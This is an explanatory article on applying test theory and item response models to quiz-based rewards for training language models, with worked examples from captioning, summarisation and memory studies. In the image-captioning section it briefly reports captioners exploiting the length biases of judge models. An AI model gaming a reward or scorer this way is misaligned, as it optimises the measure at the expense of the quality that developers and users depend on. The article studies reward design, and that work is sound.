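# Psychometric methods for quiz-based rewards in reinforcement learning

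## What a quiz reward is and what test theory measures

A quiz reward is a score for training a language model. A program computes it from answers to questions with known correct answers. Psychometrics is the theory of measuring people with tests, and examination boards use it to choose questions and to estimate how much luck affects a candidate's mark. Anyone who trains a model on quiz scores also needs to know how much of the difference between two scores is real rather than luck.

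### Learning from a checkable reward

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes an output for a prompt and receives a score for it. An optimiser then adjusts the policy so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Each sampled output is called a rollout.

The score can come from a learned judge, which is a model trained on preference data, or from a program such as a unit test or an exact-match check (Verma, 2026, *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook). Training against a program is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines it by its use of "automatically checkable" signals. The check can be very simple. One reproduction of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gave 2 points for an answer that fully matched the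 correct one, −1.5 for a partial mismatch, and −2 if the program found no readable answer, and it added or subtracted a further point for format (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*).

A score of 0.7 is neither good nor bad until there is something to compare it with. Group methods get the comparison by sampling several rollouts for the same prompt. The best known is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced to avoid training a second large network just to predict the expected reward. GRPO turns the reward R of each rollout into an advantage:

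advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. A close alternative is REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, took from earlier work and applied to language models. It compares each rollout with the others only, so that a rollout's own score never enters its yardstick:

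advantage = R − mean reward of the other rollouts

Suppose four rollouts of one prompt earn these marks on a ten-question quiz, with the share of correct answers as the reward:

| Rollout | Correct answers | GRPO advantage | RLOO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | +1.41 | +0.27 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | −1.41 | −0.27 |

If all four take an easier quiz and each gets two more right, every advantage in the table stays the same. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) also proves that subtracting the full group mean and subtracting the mean of the others differ only by a constant factor, which the learning rate absorbs. The real difference between GRPO and RLOO is therefore that GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

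For rewards that are simply right or wrong, they show that the strength of a GRPO update equals the standard deviation of the group's marks. With eight rollouts, that is 0.5 when four are right, 0.33 when one is right, and zero when all eight get the same mark. Such ties are common. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of groups of eight that give no training signal at 44%. A ten-question quiz has eleven possible scores instead of two, which should make ties rarer, but the group still gives no signal if every rollout passes all ten questions.

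### Two forms of quiz reward

In the simpler form, which is ordinary training on checkable problems, the policy answers the questions itself. For example, the prompt might be "Pens cost £2 for three. How much do twelve cost?" The policy writes its working and ends with £8, and a program compares that with the stored answer.

In the other form, the policy writes a text, and a second model, the answerer, takes the quiz using only that text. The answerer is frozen, meaning that training does not change it. If it does well, the text was probably good. *CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trains image captioners this way. If a caption mentions a "red frisbee", the answerer can identify the frisbee's colour without seeing the image. Each question with its answer key is an item, and the wrong options in a multiple-choice item are distractors.

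The second form causes most of the measurement problems, because the score depends on how the answerer reads the text as well as on what the policy writes. It also applies to more tasks, such as captioning and summarization, where there is no single correct wording for a program to match.

The idea is older than current language models. *Question Answering as an Automatic Evaluation Metric for News Article Summarization* (Eyal, Baumel and Elhadad, 2019) notes that people had written questions by hand to test summaries since at least 1998, and describes a way to automate the process. Its measure, APES, is the share of questions that a reading-comprehension program answers correctly from the summary alone. Eyal and colleagues made the questions by blanking out names in a human-written summary. The standard measure, ROUGE, counts the words a summary shares with a reference. On 204 news documents,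 APES had a correlation of 0.61 with human scores for content, about the same as the 0.60 for the best version of ROUGE.

That is a small lead on a small sample, and it did not hold up in a later comparison. *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality* (2020), which also used a small set, ranked both APES and a newer question-based measure below ROUGE at the level of single summaries. This is the level that matters for training, because a reward has to rank individual outputs and cannot average over everything a system writes.

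Arumae and Liu (2018) had already used such questions as a training reward in *Reinforced Extractive Summarization with Question-Focused Rewards*. Their summariser picked passages from a news story and received a higher reward when those passages made the missing words of a human abstract easier to predict. They required that the questions not be answerable from general knowledge alone, a condition that later quiz rewards share. Using five questions per article instead of one made almost no difference to the summaries, and they attributed this to the short texts. They developed the reward further in *Guiding Extractive Summarization with Question-Answering Rewards* (2019), where they used it alongside separate terms for fluency and length.

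Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, answered questions about a summary from both the summary and the source, and treated disagreement between the answers as a sign of factual error. A reward that instead uses questions written from the source can penalize omissions, but it may not penalize an invented detail that no question covers.

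Current work keeps the source-based design. *CapRL++* (2026) extends the caption quiz from images to video.

### Quizzes and checklists

The checklist reward, also called a rubric reward, is closely related to the quiz reward. It also breaks quality into short questions, such as whether a medical answer mentions side effects, and adds up the results. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) is an early example, aimed at tasks where no program can check the answer.

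With a checklist, a judge model reads the output and decides whether it meets the criterion. In a quiz, the answerer only picks an option based on the information in the text, and a program compares that option with a key that the question writer fixed beforehand.

*LineupRL* (2026), a study of captions for time-series charts, has both kinds of scoring side by side as baselines, with the same frozen model behind each:

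- As an answerer, the model sees only the caption and answers multiple-choice questions about the chart. The reward is the share it gets right.
- As a judge, it sees the caption and the true data and gives a grade from 1 to 10. This is one overall grade where a checklist would have many small ones, but the model's role is the same.

Both rewards come from the same scorer and range from 0 to 2, and RLOO compares eight captions per chart with each. They still give the policy quite different training signals.

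The answer key makes it possible to count the answerer's mistakes item by item, while finding a judge's mistakes takes a person or another judge. Multiple choice also has a guessing floor, which is the chance of a correct answer when the rollout gives no help. With four options, blind guessing is right about a quarter of the time, and background knowledge can raise that rate. A checklist has no such floor. A judge can pass an output that misses the criterion, but there is no number of options from which to predict how often.

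The border between quizzes and rubrics is not sharp. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) splits its criteria into those that a program can match against a known target, such as an option letter or a time, and "fuzzy" ones that a model still has to read and judge. The matched criteria have something like an answer key. Any result about the fuzzy ones needs a separate argument before it can be applied to quizzes, because the errors arise in a different way.

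### True score, reliability and validity

A student gets 14 out of 20 on a history test. Twenty other questions on the same period, or the same twenty on a better morning, might have given 12 or 17. Classical test theory, the oldest branch of psychometrics, describes this by splitting the observed score X into a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E

The true score is the average the student would get over endless independent repetitions of the test. Nobody ever observes it. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores:

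reliability = Var(T) / Var(X) = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

At a reliability of 0.5, half of the variance in the marks is noise. Since true scores cannot be observed, test designers have to estimate reliability indirectly. One way is to give the same people two equivalent versions of the test and correlate the two sets of marks. Under the theory's assumptions, that correlation equals the reliability.

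Validity is whether a score measures the quality it is meant to measure. A spelling test can rank a class in the same order every week and still be useless as a test of arithmetic. Even knowing the true score does not guarantee validity, because the true score is only the error-free result of a particular test, and that test may measure the wrong quality.

In *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues, 2019), training on a consistent but invalid reward made summaries much less readable. The reward was ROUGE, a fixed formula that always gives the same score to the same summary and reference. Training on it raised one version of the measure from 37.4 to 41.6, but when people rated summaries of 50 articles on a ten-point scale, readability fell from 7.07 to 2.14. Training on a mix of ROUGE and question-answering scores kept readability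 at 6.96 and raised relevance from 5.82 to 6.21. This result is encouraging for quizzes, but it doesn't isolate their effect, because the reward also included ROUGE and the researchers had fitted the weights of the mix to human ratings.

The roles in a school test map onto training as follows:

| School test | Policy answers the quiz | Answerer takes the quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Examinee | The rollout, one attempt at the questions | The rollout, one text |
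| Test | The questions in the prompt | The quiz on the source |
| Scorer | A program with the key | The answerer, then a program with the key |

The examinee is the rollout, not the policy, because a group method removes the policy's general level when it subtracts the mean. The answerer does not fit neatly into one role, because it scores the rollout by choosing answers, as a pupil would. Its own knowledge and mistakes therefore affect the rollout's score. Early work already had this problem. When Eyal and colleagues used APES to score human-written reference summaries, the summaries got only 85.5%, even though the questions came from those same summaries.

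### Only differences within a group count

A test's reliability depends on the population of examinees. A reading test that ranks pupils well across a whole school may barely distinguish between pupils in one selective class. In group training, the population is even narrower, with perhaps eight outputs from the same model for the same prompt.

The score can be split further into a part P that the whole group shares, the rollout's own true difference T, and error E. P covers how easy the prompt is, how hard the quiz is and how capable the answerer is in general. Subtracting the group mean removes P. If P contributes 0.040 to the variance of scores across a training set, and T and E contribute 0.005 each, the quiz's reliability is 0.045/0.050, or 0.9, over all rollouts, but only 0.005/0.010, or 0.5, within a group. The optimiser uses only the differences within a group, so a quiz writer who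 checks reliability over all rollouts could badly overestimate how reliable the reward is for training.

The effect of noise on training depends on the method. Under RLOO, chance errors average out over many groups, so low reliability mainly slows training. An error that consistently favours some kind of text, such as longer text, does not average out, and the policy learns to produce that kind of text. Chance errors are more of a problem under GRPO because it divides by the group's standard deviation. For example, if eight equally good rollouts are scored on a twenty-question quiz and one gets a single extra mark through a lucky guess, RLOO gives that rollout an advantage of 0.05. GRPO gives it 2.65, the same advantage it would give the only correct solution among eight attempts at a maths problem.

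A quiz can also be free of error and still lead to slow learning. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward of any kind, even one that ranks every pair of outputs correctly, can make learning very slow if it gives nearly the same score to all the outputs a policy is likely to produce. Their lower bound on the training time for a given improvement scales with the inverse cube root of the reward's variance within prompts, so an eightfold drop in variance doubles the bound. Their experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, fit the theory. Adding random noise to the scores would not help, because the variance has to come from differences between the outputs.

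They also prove that a reward can separate one model's outputs well and another's hardly at all. The same should hold for quizzes, because an item's usefulness depends on where the current policy's rollouts differ. Test designers describe this fit using the item's difficulty and its discrimination, which is how sharply it separates better test takers from worse ones.

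## How a separate model's answers become a reward

In the caption quiz of *CapRL*, a language model that cannot process images answers the questions, so its only information about a particular picture comes from the caption.

### From an image to a score

First, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large model that takes both images and text as input, writes five multiple-choice questions with answers for each image. A filter then discards any questions that a model can answer without the image. This leaves about 75,000 photographs, charts and documents with usable questions.

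Training then repeats four steps:

1. The policy, the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B, looks at an image and writes a group of captions.
2. For each caption, a program draws N questions about the image at random and shuffles their options.
3. The answerer, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, reads the caption and chooses an option for each question.
4. The program compares each choice with the key and averages the results.

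The reward for a caption c is therefore

R(c) = (1/N) × [r(c, q₁) + r(c, q₂) + … + r(c, q_N)]

where r is 1 if the answerer chooses the right option and 0 if it does not. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages within the group.

Suppose the program draws four questions about a photograph of a dog on a beach. The caption lets the answerer work out the dog's breed, the colour of its collar and the number of boats, but it leaves out the weather. The reward is 0.75 if the answerer gets the weather wrong and 1 if it guesses right. The program can also draw the same question twice with the options reordered, so N is the number of answers marked, not the number of separate facts tested.

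The answerer receives the caption exactly as the policy wrote it, so the policy can use any style and the reward needs no extra term for format.

### Results on images

Xing and colleagues tested the captions with Prism, an evaluation that works much like the reward. A text-only model answers benchmark questions about an image from the caption alone. For comparison, they trained the same 3B captioner against two judges that graded captions directly.

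| Captioner | Reward used in training | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | None | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | None | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Grade from UnifiedReward | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Grade from another Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 42.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Quiz | 48.3 |

After training with the quiz, a 3B model matched a 72B model from the same family, but its gains varied by benchmark. Its score rose from 40.2 to 64.8 on InfoVQA, which asks about infographics, and from 65.6 to 80.5 on ChartQA. On MathVision, a set of mathematical problems with pictures, it rose only from 22.6 to 23.4, probably because a caption can give a small answering model the numbers in a picture, but the model still has to do the maths.

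Prism also favours the quiz-trained captioner, because the answerer in the test is a fine-tuned version of the one in training. For a more independent check, the researchers used their captioner to write new captions for the images in two existing datasets, then trained fresh vision-language models on either the old or the new captions. These models receive the images directly when tested, so no separate answerer is involved. With the images unchanged, the new captions raised the average score across twelve benchmarks from 57.1 to 59.9 for one dataset and from 56.7 to 58.7 for the other.

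Both judges were biased by caption length, and the captioners learned to exploit this. UnifiedReward gave higher scores to short captions, and the Qwen judge gave higher scores to long ones. Xing and colleagues attribute UnifiedReward's bias to the brief image descriptions in its training data. Training against UnifiedReward made the captioner worse than before.

The judges were vision-language models and the answerer was a text-only model, so the comparison varied the type of model as well as the type of reward. The result therefore doesn't show that quizzes beat judges in general. A fair comparison would use the same model as judge and answerer.

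### Picking one series out of four

*LineupRL* makes that comparison and adds a third kind of reward. It deals with time series (measurements over time, such as electricity demand). The policy receives a plain line chart and describes it. A frozen text-only model with 14 billion parameters then receives the description and four series as printed numbers, and has to choose the series that the description fits.

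The program asks four times, with the true series in a different position each time, and computes

reward = 2 × (number of correct choices / 4)

The three distractors are real series with similar overall statistics, so a vague caption receives little reward. One series in the study starts at about 68, falls to about 16 by time step 6 and recovers to about 33. A caption that mentions only a sharp fall and a partial recovery might fit all four candidates, but adding the numbers and times would probably make it fit only one.

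The lineup is in effect a one-question quiz that nobody has to write. The program can grade the choice because it put the true series on the list. But a correct choice only supports the caption as a whole. A caption can contain a false sentence and still fit the true series better than it fits the other three, and the researchers warn that their reward does not guarantee that every statement is correct.

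### One scorer, three rewards

The researchers trained the same captioner, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, in three separate runs, each with a different reward: the lineup, a quiz that follows the *CapRL* recipe, or a judge's overall grade. All three runs used the same 14B scoring model and the same optimiser settings. The quiz run had 7,243 charts, against 9,500 for the others, because some charts had too few usable questions. From each run, the researchers kept the version that scored best on its own reward on a validation set, so the final tests did not influence the selection.

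The captions were then tested in several ways. For identification, two other models that took no part in training had to pick the described series out of four, where chance is 0.25. For entailment, a language-inference model checked how many reference descriptions follow from the caption. For forecasting, a small predictor estimated the next values of the series from the caption alone. BEDTime and CaTS-Bench are benchmarks that pair time series with descriptions. The table shows forecasting results for two of the four datasets used.

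| Measure | Untrained | Lineup | Quiz | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEDTime identification | 0.550 | 0.709 | 0.448 | 0.544 |
| BEDTime entailment | 0.296 | 0.400 | 0.286 | 0.118 |
| CaTS-Bench identification | 0.751 | 0.886 | 0.599 | 0.694 |
| CaTS-Bench entailment | 0.352 | 0.611 | 0.299 | 0.033 |
| Forecasting error, ETTh2 | 0.306 | 0.181 | 0.378 | 0.238 |
| Forecasting error, electricity demand | 0.575 | 0.204 | 0.326 | 0.339 |

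(For the two error rows, lower is better.)

The lineup captioner was best on every row. Its training on identification partly explains its lead there, but it also led on entailment and forecasting, which are quite different tasks.

Training with the quiz made the captions less useful for identification, but it cut the error on electricity demand by more than two fifths. The judge-trained captions helped the predictor on both datasets in the table, although they did badly on entailment.

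The judge did better on identification on both benchmarks and the quiz did better on entailment on both, so neither was clearly better overall. On images, *CapRL* had found that the quiz did much better than either judge. An answer key is evidently not enough to make a reward good, and the quality of the questions can determine the result.

Each captioner came from a single training run. Scoring the same captions twice changes an identification score by only about 0.005, so gaps of 0.1 are too large to be evaluation noise. Scores could vary more between training runs, but nobody measured that variation.

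### Why the quiz worked on pictures and failed on charts

The policy learned to pass the quiz, as the answerer's accuracy on validation charts rose from 28.7% to 61.9% during training. The optimiser was raising the reward as intended, so the problem was what the reward measured.

A vision-language model, qwen-vl-max, wrote the questions. It saw each chart but not the underlying numbers, and produced 95,329 questions. *LineupRL* then checked every one against the data, using a language model to choose the measurements and ordinary code to make them:

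| Result of the check | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| The original answer was correct | 27.9% |
| The question was usable but had the wrong answer | 21.5% |
| The question was ambiguous, wrong or impossible to compute | 50.6% |

Only the 27.9% of questions that passed the check went into training, so the policy was not learning from wrong answer keys. But the resulting quiz was very narrow. In 99.4% of its questions, the four options were time intervals. A typical question would be whether the highest value falls between steps 0 and 3 or between steps 4 and 7.

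Such a question rewards a caption for stating when something happens but not for stating how high the peak is, although magnitudes help to tell similar series apart. The question writer had instructions not to ask for exact values, because the points on the charts had no value labels. In the researchers' example, the quiz-trained caption gives 21 time positions and no values.

Not all charts cause this problem, though. *CapRL* made some of its largest gains on charts and infographics. Many of those images print their labels and figures, so a question writer can read the answer directly. When a chart shows only a line without printed values, the question writer has to estimate them, and its estimates were often wrong. The type of image probably matters less than whether the question writer can extract facts from it reliably.

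The result is therefore evidence against quizzes that a vision model writes from an unlabelled chart, but weaker evidence against quizzes on time series in general. For example, code could find the largest value in the raw data and write a question about it with an answer key that is certain to be correct, but *LineupRL* did not train a captioner on that kind of quiz.

### The effect of a smaller scorer

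Running a 14B scorer on every rollout takes a lot of compute, so the researchers repeated the lineup training with 7B and 3B scorers. Everything else stayed the same, including the models that evaluated the captions.

| Scorer in training | BEDTime identification | BEDTime entailment | CaTS-Bench identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | 0.709 | 0.400 | 0.886 |
| 7B | 0.710 | 0.287 | 0.850 |
| 3B | 0.715 | 0.270 | 0.830 |

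Scorer size made no difference on BEDTime identification, but with the 3B or 7B scorer, BEDTime entailment ended slightly below the untrained captioner's 0.296. The 7B scorer also led to captions with 37% more forecasting error than the 14B scorer.

To find out why, the researchers gave all three scorers reference captions that none of the trained captioners had written. They rescaled accuracy so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

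(accuracy − 1/4) / (1 − 1/4)

On captions for the validation charts, the 14B scorer reached 0.701, the 7B scorer 0.641 and the 3B scorer 0.455. On BEDTime's captions, the scores were 0.194, 0.147 and 0.038, so the 3B scorer was close to guessing. A weak scorer gives a noisier reward and may reward only the differences that are easiest to see.

A 3B answerer was enough for *CapRL*, but the task was easier. An answerer can find the colour of a frisbee from one phrase in a caption, but to match a description to four columns of numbers, it must follow each series from start to end. The right size for the answerer therefore depends on the task, and a designer can estimate it before training by giving candidate answerers some good captions and counting how many items they get right.

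### Quizzes on text

The same method works when the source is also text. The policy writes something shorter than the source, such as a summary, and the answerer must answer the questions using only that. Writing the questions is easier in this case because a language model can read the source directly.

*Less Is More* (2025) uses a simple version to compress context for question answering. A policy writes a summary, and a frozen model answers the question with the summary in front of it. The answers are free text, so there are no options to guess among, but the program needs a rule for answers that are nearly right. It combines two scores. Exact match gives 1 only if the answer is identical to the key. F1 gives partial credit for shared words:

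F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the key)

If the key is "Marie Curie" and the model answers "Curie", exact match gives 0 and F1 gives 2/3.

**Agent memory.** An agent that works through long conversations cannot keep all of them in view, so it needs notes. Wang, Takanobu and colleagues (2025), in *Mem-α*, trained a 4B model to write them. The model reads a conversation in pieces and adds, changes or deletes entries. After the last piece, a fixed search tool finds the entries that best match each question, and a frozen 32B model answers from them. The share of correct answers is the main part of the reward on a typical dataset, and three other terms go with it:

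reward = correct answers + successful memory commands + 0.05 × compression + 0.1 × valid entries

The 32B model also judges whether each change to the memory makes sense. This judgment is the last term and makes up a small part of the reward, with the rest coming from the quiz.

Training raised the average validation score from 0.389 to 0.642, compared with 0.567 for searching the original conversations. On MemoryAgentBench, a separate benchmark with much longer inputs, the trained model scored 0.592, compared with 0.502 for searching the originals.

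The quiz accounts for only part of the improvement. When Wang and colleagues removed the judged term, the validation average fell from 0.642 to 0.543. That is still well above the untrained model, but it suggests that later questions alone were a poor training signal for writing orderly notes. Raising the weight on compression from 0.05 to 0.4 lowered the average more, to 0.509, and shrank the memory by more than half.

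The search tool also affects the score. It matches words, so it can miss an entry that phrases a fact differently from the question. The policy would then lose a mark even though it had written the fact down.

**Long documents.** In *Mem-α*, every action in a conversation gets the same quiz mark, although only some actions affected the answers. *MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) tries to fix this credit-assignment problem. Its policy reads a scientific paper in pieces of 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and, after each piece, rewrites a summary of at most 500 tokens. At the end, a frozen reader answers five multiple-choice questions using only the final summary.

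In the evaluation, the reader can also choose "Insufficient information". A correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1/3, so blind guessing among four options averages zero. The researchers tested 338 papers:

| Training of the summariser | Score (%) | Abstentions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None, instructions only | 31.3 | 68.1 |
| Reward from the final task only | 54.4 | 43.7 |
| Final task plus rewards at each step | 66.4 | 32.0 |

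The scores and abstention rates together imply that fewer than 3% of the answers given were wrong in each case. The reader mostly abstained when the summary lacked the information, and the gains came from summaries that contained the answers to more of the questions.

The rewards at each step work like a quiz without a discrete answer. A separate model, called a critic, estimates how probable the correct answer Y is with the current summary z, and again with a placeholder for a missing summary:

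step reward = log p(Y given z) − log p(Y given no summary)

Subtracting the second term gives the summary no reward for questions anyone could answer. Another reward depends on whether each new summary follows from the previous one and the latest piece of text. This discourages the policy from adding plausible material that is not in the paper.

The policy needed both step rewards. With only the first added to the final task, it scored 51.5, lower than with the final task alone. The researchers faded out the step rewards midway through training so that the policy finished by learning from the final task. Without the fade, it scored 57.1 instead of 66.4. The step rewards helped most with details from early in the paper, which the policy has to carry through many rewrites. They raised the score on questions about those details from 32.2 to 48.6.

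Jeong and colleagues also trained a model to keep notes about a chatbot's user, this time with a judge's rating of the final notes as the task reward. Training on the rating alone produced notes that the judge rated 8.79 out of 10, close to the 9.00 for the full method. But a chatbot that used the notes received satisfaction scores 0.30 points lower than one with no notes. The final rating did not penalise mistakes made earlier in the conversation, when the chatbot was already relying on the notes. A quiz given only at the end could miss the same mistakes.

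The answer key can also come from a person's real behaviour. In *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling*, Berthon and van der Schaar (2025) trained a model to read a learner's past answers and summarise what the learner knows. A second model uses the summary to predict the learner's other answers, and the first model's reward depends on how accurate those predictions are.

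*High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (Arora, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method used at LinkedIn. A 1.7B policy summarises a member's profile and recent activity, and a larger frozen model predicts from that summary whether the member will apply for a particular job. The answer key is what the member actually did, so nobody has to write or label anything. However, the key is noisy, because people skip jobs for reasons that no profile reveals. The summaries kept getting longer until the researchers added a length penalty, which held them at about 150 tokens.

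A yes-or-no prediction gives the policy very little to learn from, since every summary that leads to the right answer gets the same mark. Arora and colleagues therefore also tried a reward based on the frozen model's confidence. If the member did apply, the reward is

log p(yes) − log p(no)

and if the member did not, the sign is reversed. Suppose one summary gives a probability of 0.6 that the member will apply, another gives 0.9, and the member applies. Both predictions are right, so a right-or-wrong reward gives both summaries 1. The confidence-based reward gives them 0.41 and 2.20, so the policy can learn from the difference between them with just one question.

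## Item response models and the information in one question

The usual quiz reward is the share of correct answers, which weights every question equally. But questions differ in difficulty, and rollouts are not always scored on the same ones. *CapRL* draws questions at random, so one caption may get three easy questions while another caption of the same image gets three hard ones. Part of the difference between their scores is then due to luck.

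Item response theory (IRT) separates the difficulty of the questions from the ability of the examinee. An IRT model gives the probability that a given examinee answers a given question correctly. In a quiz reward, the examinee is the rollout, and its ability, written θ (theta), is the quality of its text. Quality here means only how well the text conveys the quiz's facts to one particular answerer.

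### From one parameter to four

The simplest version is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. Each item has a single number, its difficulty b, on the same scale as quality. The pass probability is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

In the Rasch model, a rollout's chance of passing a question depends only on the gap between the rollout's quality and the question's difficulty. A rollout whose quality equals the difficulty passes half the time, one that is a unit better passes 73% of the time, and one that is a unit worse passes 27% of the time. For a photograph of a dog on a beach, "What animal is in the picture?" is easy because even a poor caption mentions the dog, while "What is the name on the boat?" is hard. If the Rasch model holds and all rollouts take the same questions, the number of correct answers contains all the information the answers give about a rollout's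 quality.

The two-parameter model adds the discrimination a:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

With a = 1.5, the pass probability rises from 0.18 one unit below the difficulty to 0.82 one unit above it. The guidelines in *Measuring visual ability in linguistically diverse populations* class values of a from 1.35 to 1.69 as high, so this item discriminates well. With a = 0.5, the probability rises only from 0.38 to 0.62. An item discriminates poorly if captions mention the detail more or less by chance, or if the question is so vague that the answerer can misread it even with a good caption.

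In both models a hopeless rollout almost never passes, which is wrong for multiple choice. The three-parameter model therefore adds the guessing floor c:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

This model is common for multiple-choice exams, and *Optimal Item Calibration in the Context of the Swedish Scholastic Aptitude Test* applies it to Sweden's university admission test. With four options, c starts at about 0.25, so the probability of passing when ability equals the question's difficulty is 0.625 instead of 0.5.

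General knowledge can raise the floor above one over the number of options, as with the colour of a fire engine, and a very tempting distractor can lower it. *Analyzing Force Concept Inventory with Item Response Theory* (2010), a study of a physics test, estimated a floor of 0 for one question and attributed it to a strong distractor. *Estimation of Person Ability under Rapid and Effortful Responding* notes that floors on human tests are often below the rate for random guessing, most likely because weak candidates judge badly instead of choosing at random. Similarly, if a caption mentions a red frisbee but not the dog's blue collar, an answerer may choose "red" when asked about the collar.

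The four-parameter model adds a ceiling d below 1:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

*Bridging Item Response Theory and Factor Analysis* (2024) explains that the ceiling on human tests allows for slips and inattention. In a quiz reward, it allows for an answerer that misreads an excellent caption or for a mistake in the answer key. The human-written summaries scored only 85.5% on questions made from those same summaries, which suggests that ceilings well below 1 are realistic, at least for older answerers.

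The table gives pass probabilities for one item under each model. Discrimination is 1 in the Rasch model and 1.5 in the others.

| Quality minus difficulty | Rasch | Two-parameter | Three-parameter, c = 0.25 | Four-parameter, c = 0.25, d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| +1 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
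| +2 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

Item response models with more parameters do not necessarily predict answers better. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) fitted the first three models to the answers of 172 language models on 22 benchmark datasets. They measured the fit by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher predicted pass probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The Rasch model reached 0.83 on held-out answers, and the models with more parameters did no better, probably because there were too few test takers to estimate the extra parameters well.

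*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) also found only small differences. The study used judged checklist criteria instead of quiz questions, and the average AUC was 86.4% with one parameter, 87.1% with two, 87.0% with three and 86.6% with four.

Unlike checklists, quizzes can offer options to guess among, so a quiz designer still has to account for guessing. A model that leaves out the guessing floor can still have a high AUC, because AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, and the floor raises the lower end of an item's curve without changing which examinees are more likely to pass it. But its estimate of how much evidence one correct answer provides will be wrong.

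### The information in one answer

An answer is good evidence about quality if a somewhat better or worse rollout would probably have led to a different result. Fisher information measures this:

I(θ) = (slope of P at θ)² / (P × (1 − P))

The signal is the slope, the change in pass probability for a small change in quality, and the noise is P × (1 − P), the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer.

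In the two-parameter model, the slope equals a × P × (1 − P), and the formula reduces to

I(θ) = a² × P × (1 − P)

P × (1 − P) is largest when P is 0.5, which happens when quality equals difficulty, so the information peaks there at a²/4. A question that nearly every rollout passes, or nearly every rollout fails, gives almost no information. Doubling the discrimination makes the peak four times as high but half as wide, so a question with very high discrimination is useful only for rollouts whose quality is close to its difficulty.

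Guessing makes the slope shallower and mixes lucky answers in with real ones. Writing P₀ for the pass probability that the same item would have without guessing, the information becomes

I(θ) = a² × P₀ × (1 − P₀) × (P − c) / P

The new factor, (P − c)/P, is the part of the pass probability that lies above the floor. For an item with a = 1.5 it has these effects:

| Quality minus difficulty | Information without guessing | Information with c = 0.25 | Share that remains |
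|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 12% |
| −1 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 35% |
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 60% |
| +1 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 71% |
| +2 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 74% |

Guessing on four-option questions removes at least a quarter of the information at every level of rollout quality, and far more for weak rollouts. When quality equals the question's difficulty, 1.7 four-option questions give as much information as one question that can't be guessed. The number rises to 2.8 when quality is one unit below the difficulty, and to 8 when it is two units below. A policy that starts out weak will therefore get its noisiest rewards at the start of training, unless the quiz includes questions easy enough for its first attempts.

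The peak also moves slightly. If o stands for e^(a(θ − b)), the information is proportional to o² / ((1 + o)² × (c + o)). Setting the derivative to zero gives o² − o − 2c = 0, so the peak is at

θ = b + (1/a) × ln((1 + √(1 + 8c)) / 2)

Without guessing, a question is most informative at ability b. With c = 0.25 and a = 1.5, the most informative point is 0.21 units above b, where the information is 0.35, barely more than the 0.34 at b. *Application and Simulation of Computerized Adaptive Tests Through the Package catsim* (De Rizzo Meneghetti and Aquino Junior, 2017) gives general formulas that also cover the four-parameter model, which adds a ceiling d. A ceiling below 1 mostly reduces information about good rollouts. In the same example, lowering d from 1 to 0.9 halves the information one unit above b, from 0.24 to 0.12.

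If the answers are independent, the information from the items adds up, and the standard error of the estimated quality is about 1/√(total information). For a rollout whose quality equals the items' difficulty, ten of the example items give a standard error of 0.42 without guessing and 0.54 with it. For a rollout one unit lower in quality, the standard errors are 0.55 and 0.92. With a standard error of 0.92, a ten-question quiz can easily put two weak rollouts in the wrong order even if their qualities differ by a whole unit.

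Rollouts in one group may differ by much less than that. Suppose their qualities have a standard deviation of 0.3. A reliability of 0.5 within the group then requires a standard error of 0.3 as well, which corresponds to a total information of about 11. Even if every item had exactly the right difficulty, the quiz would need about 20 items without guessing, or 33 with four options.

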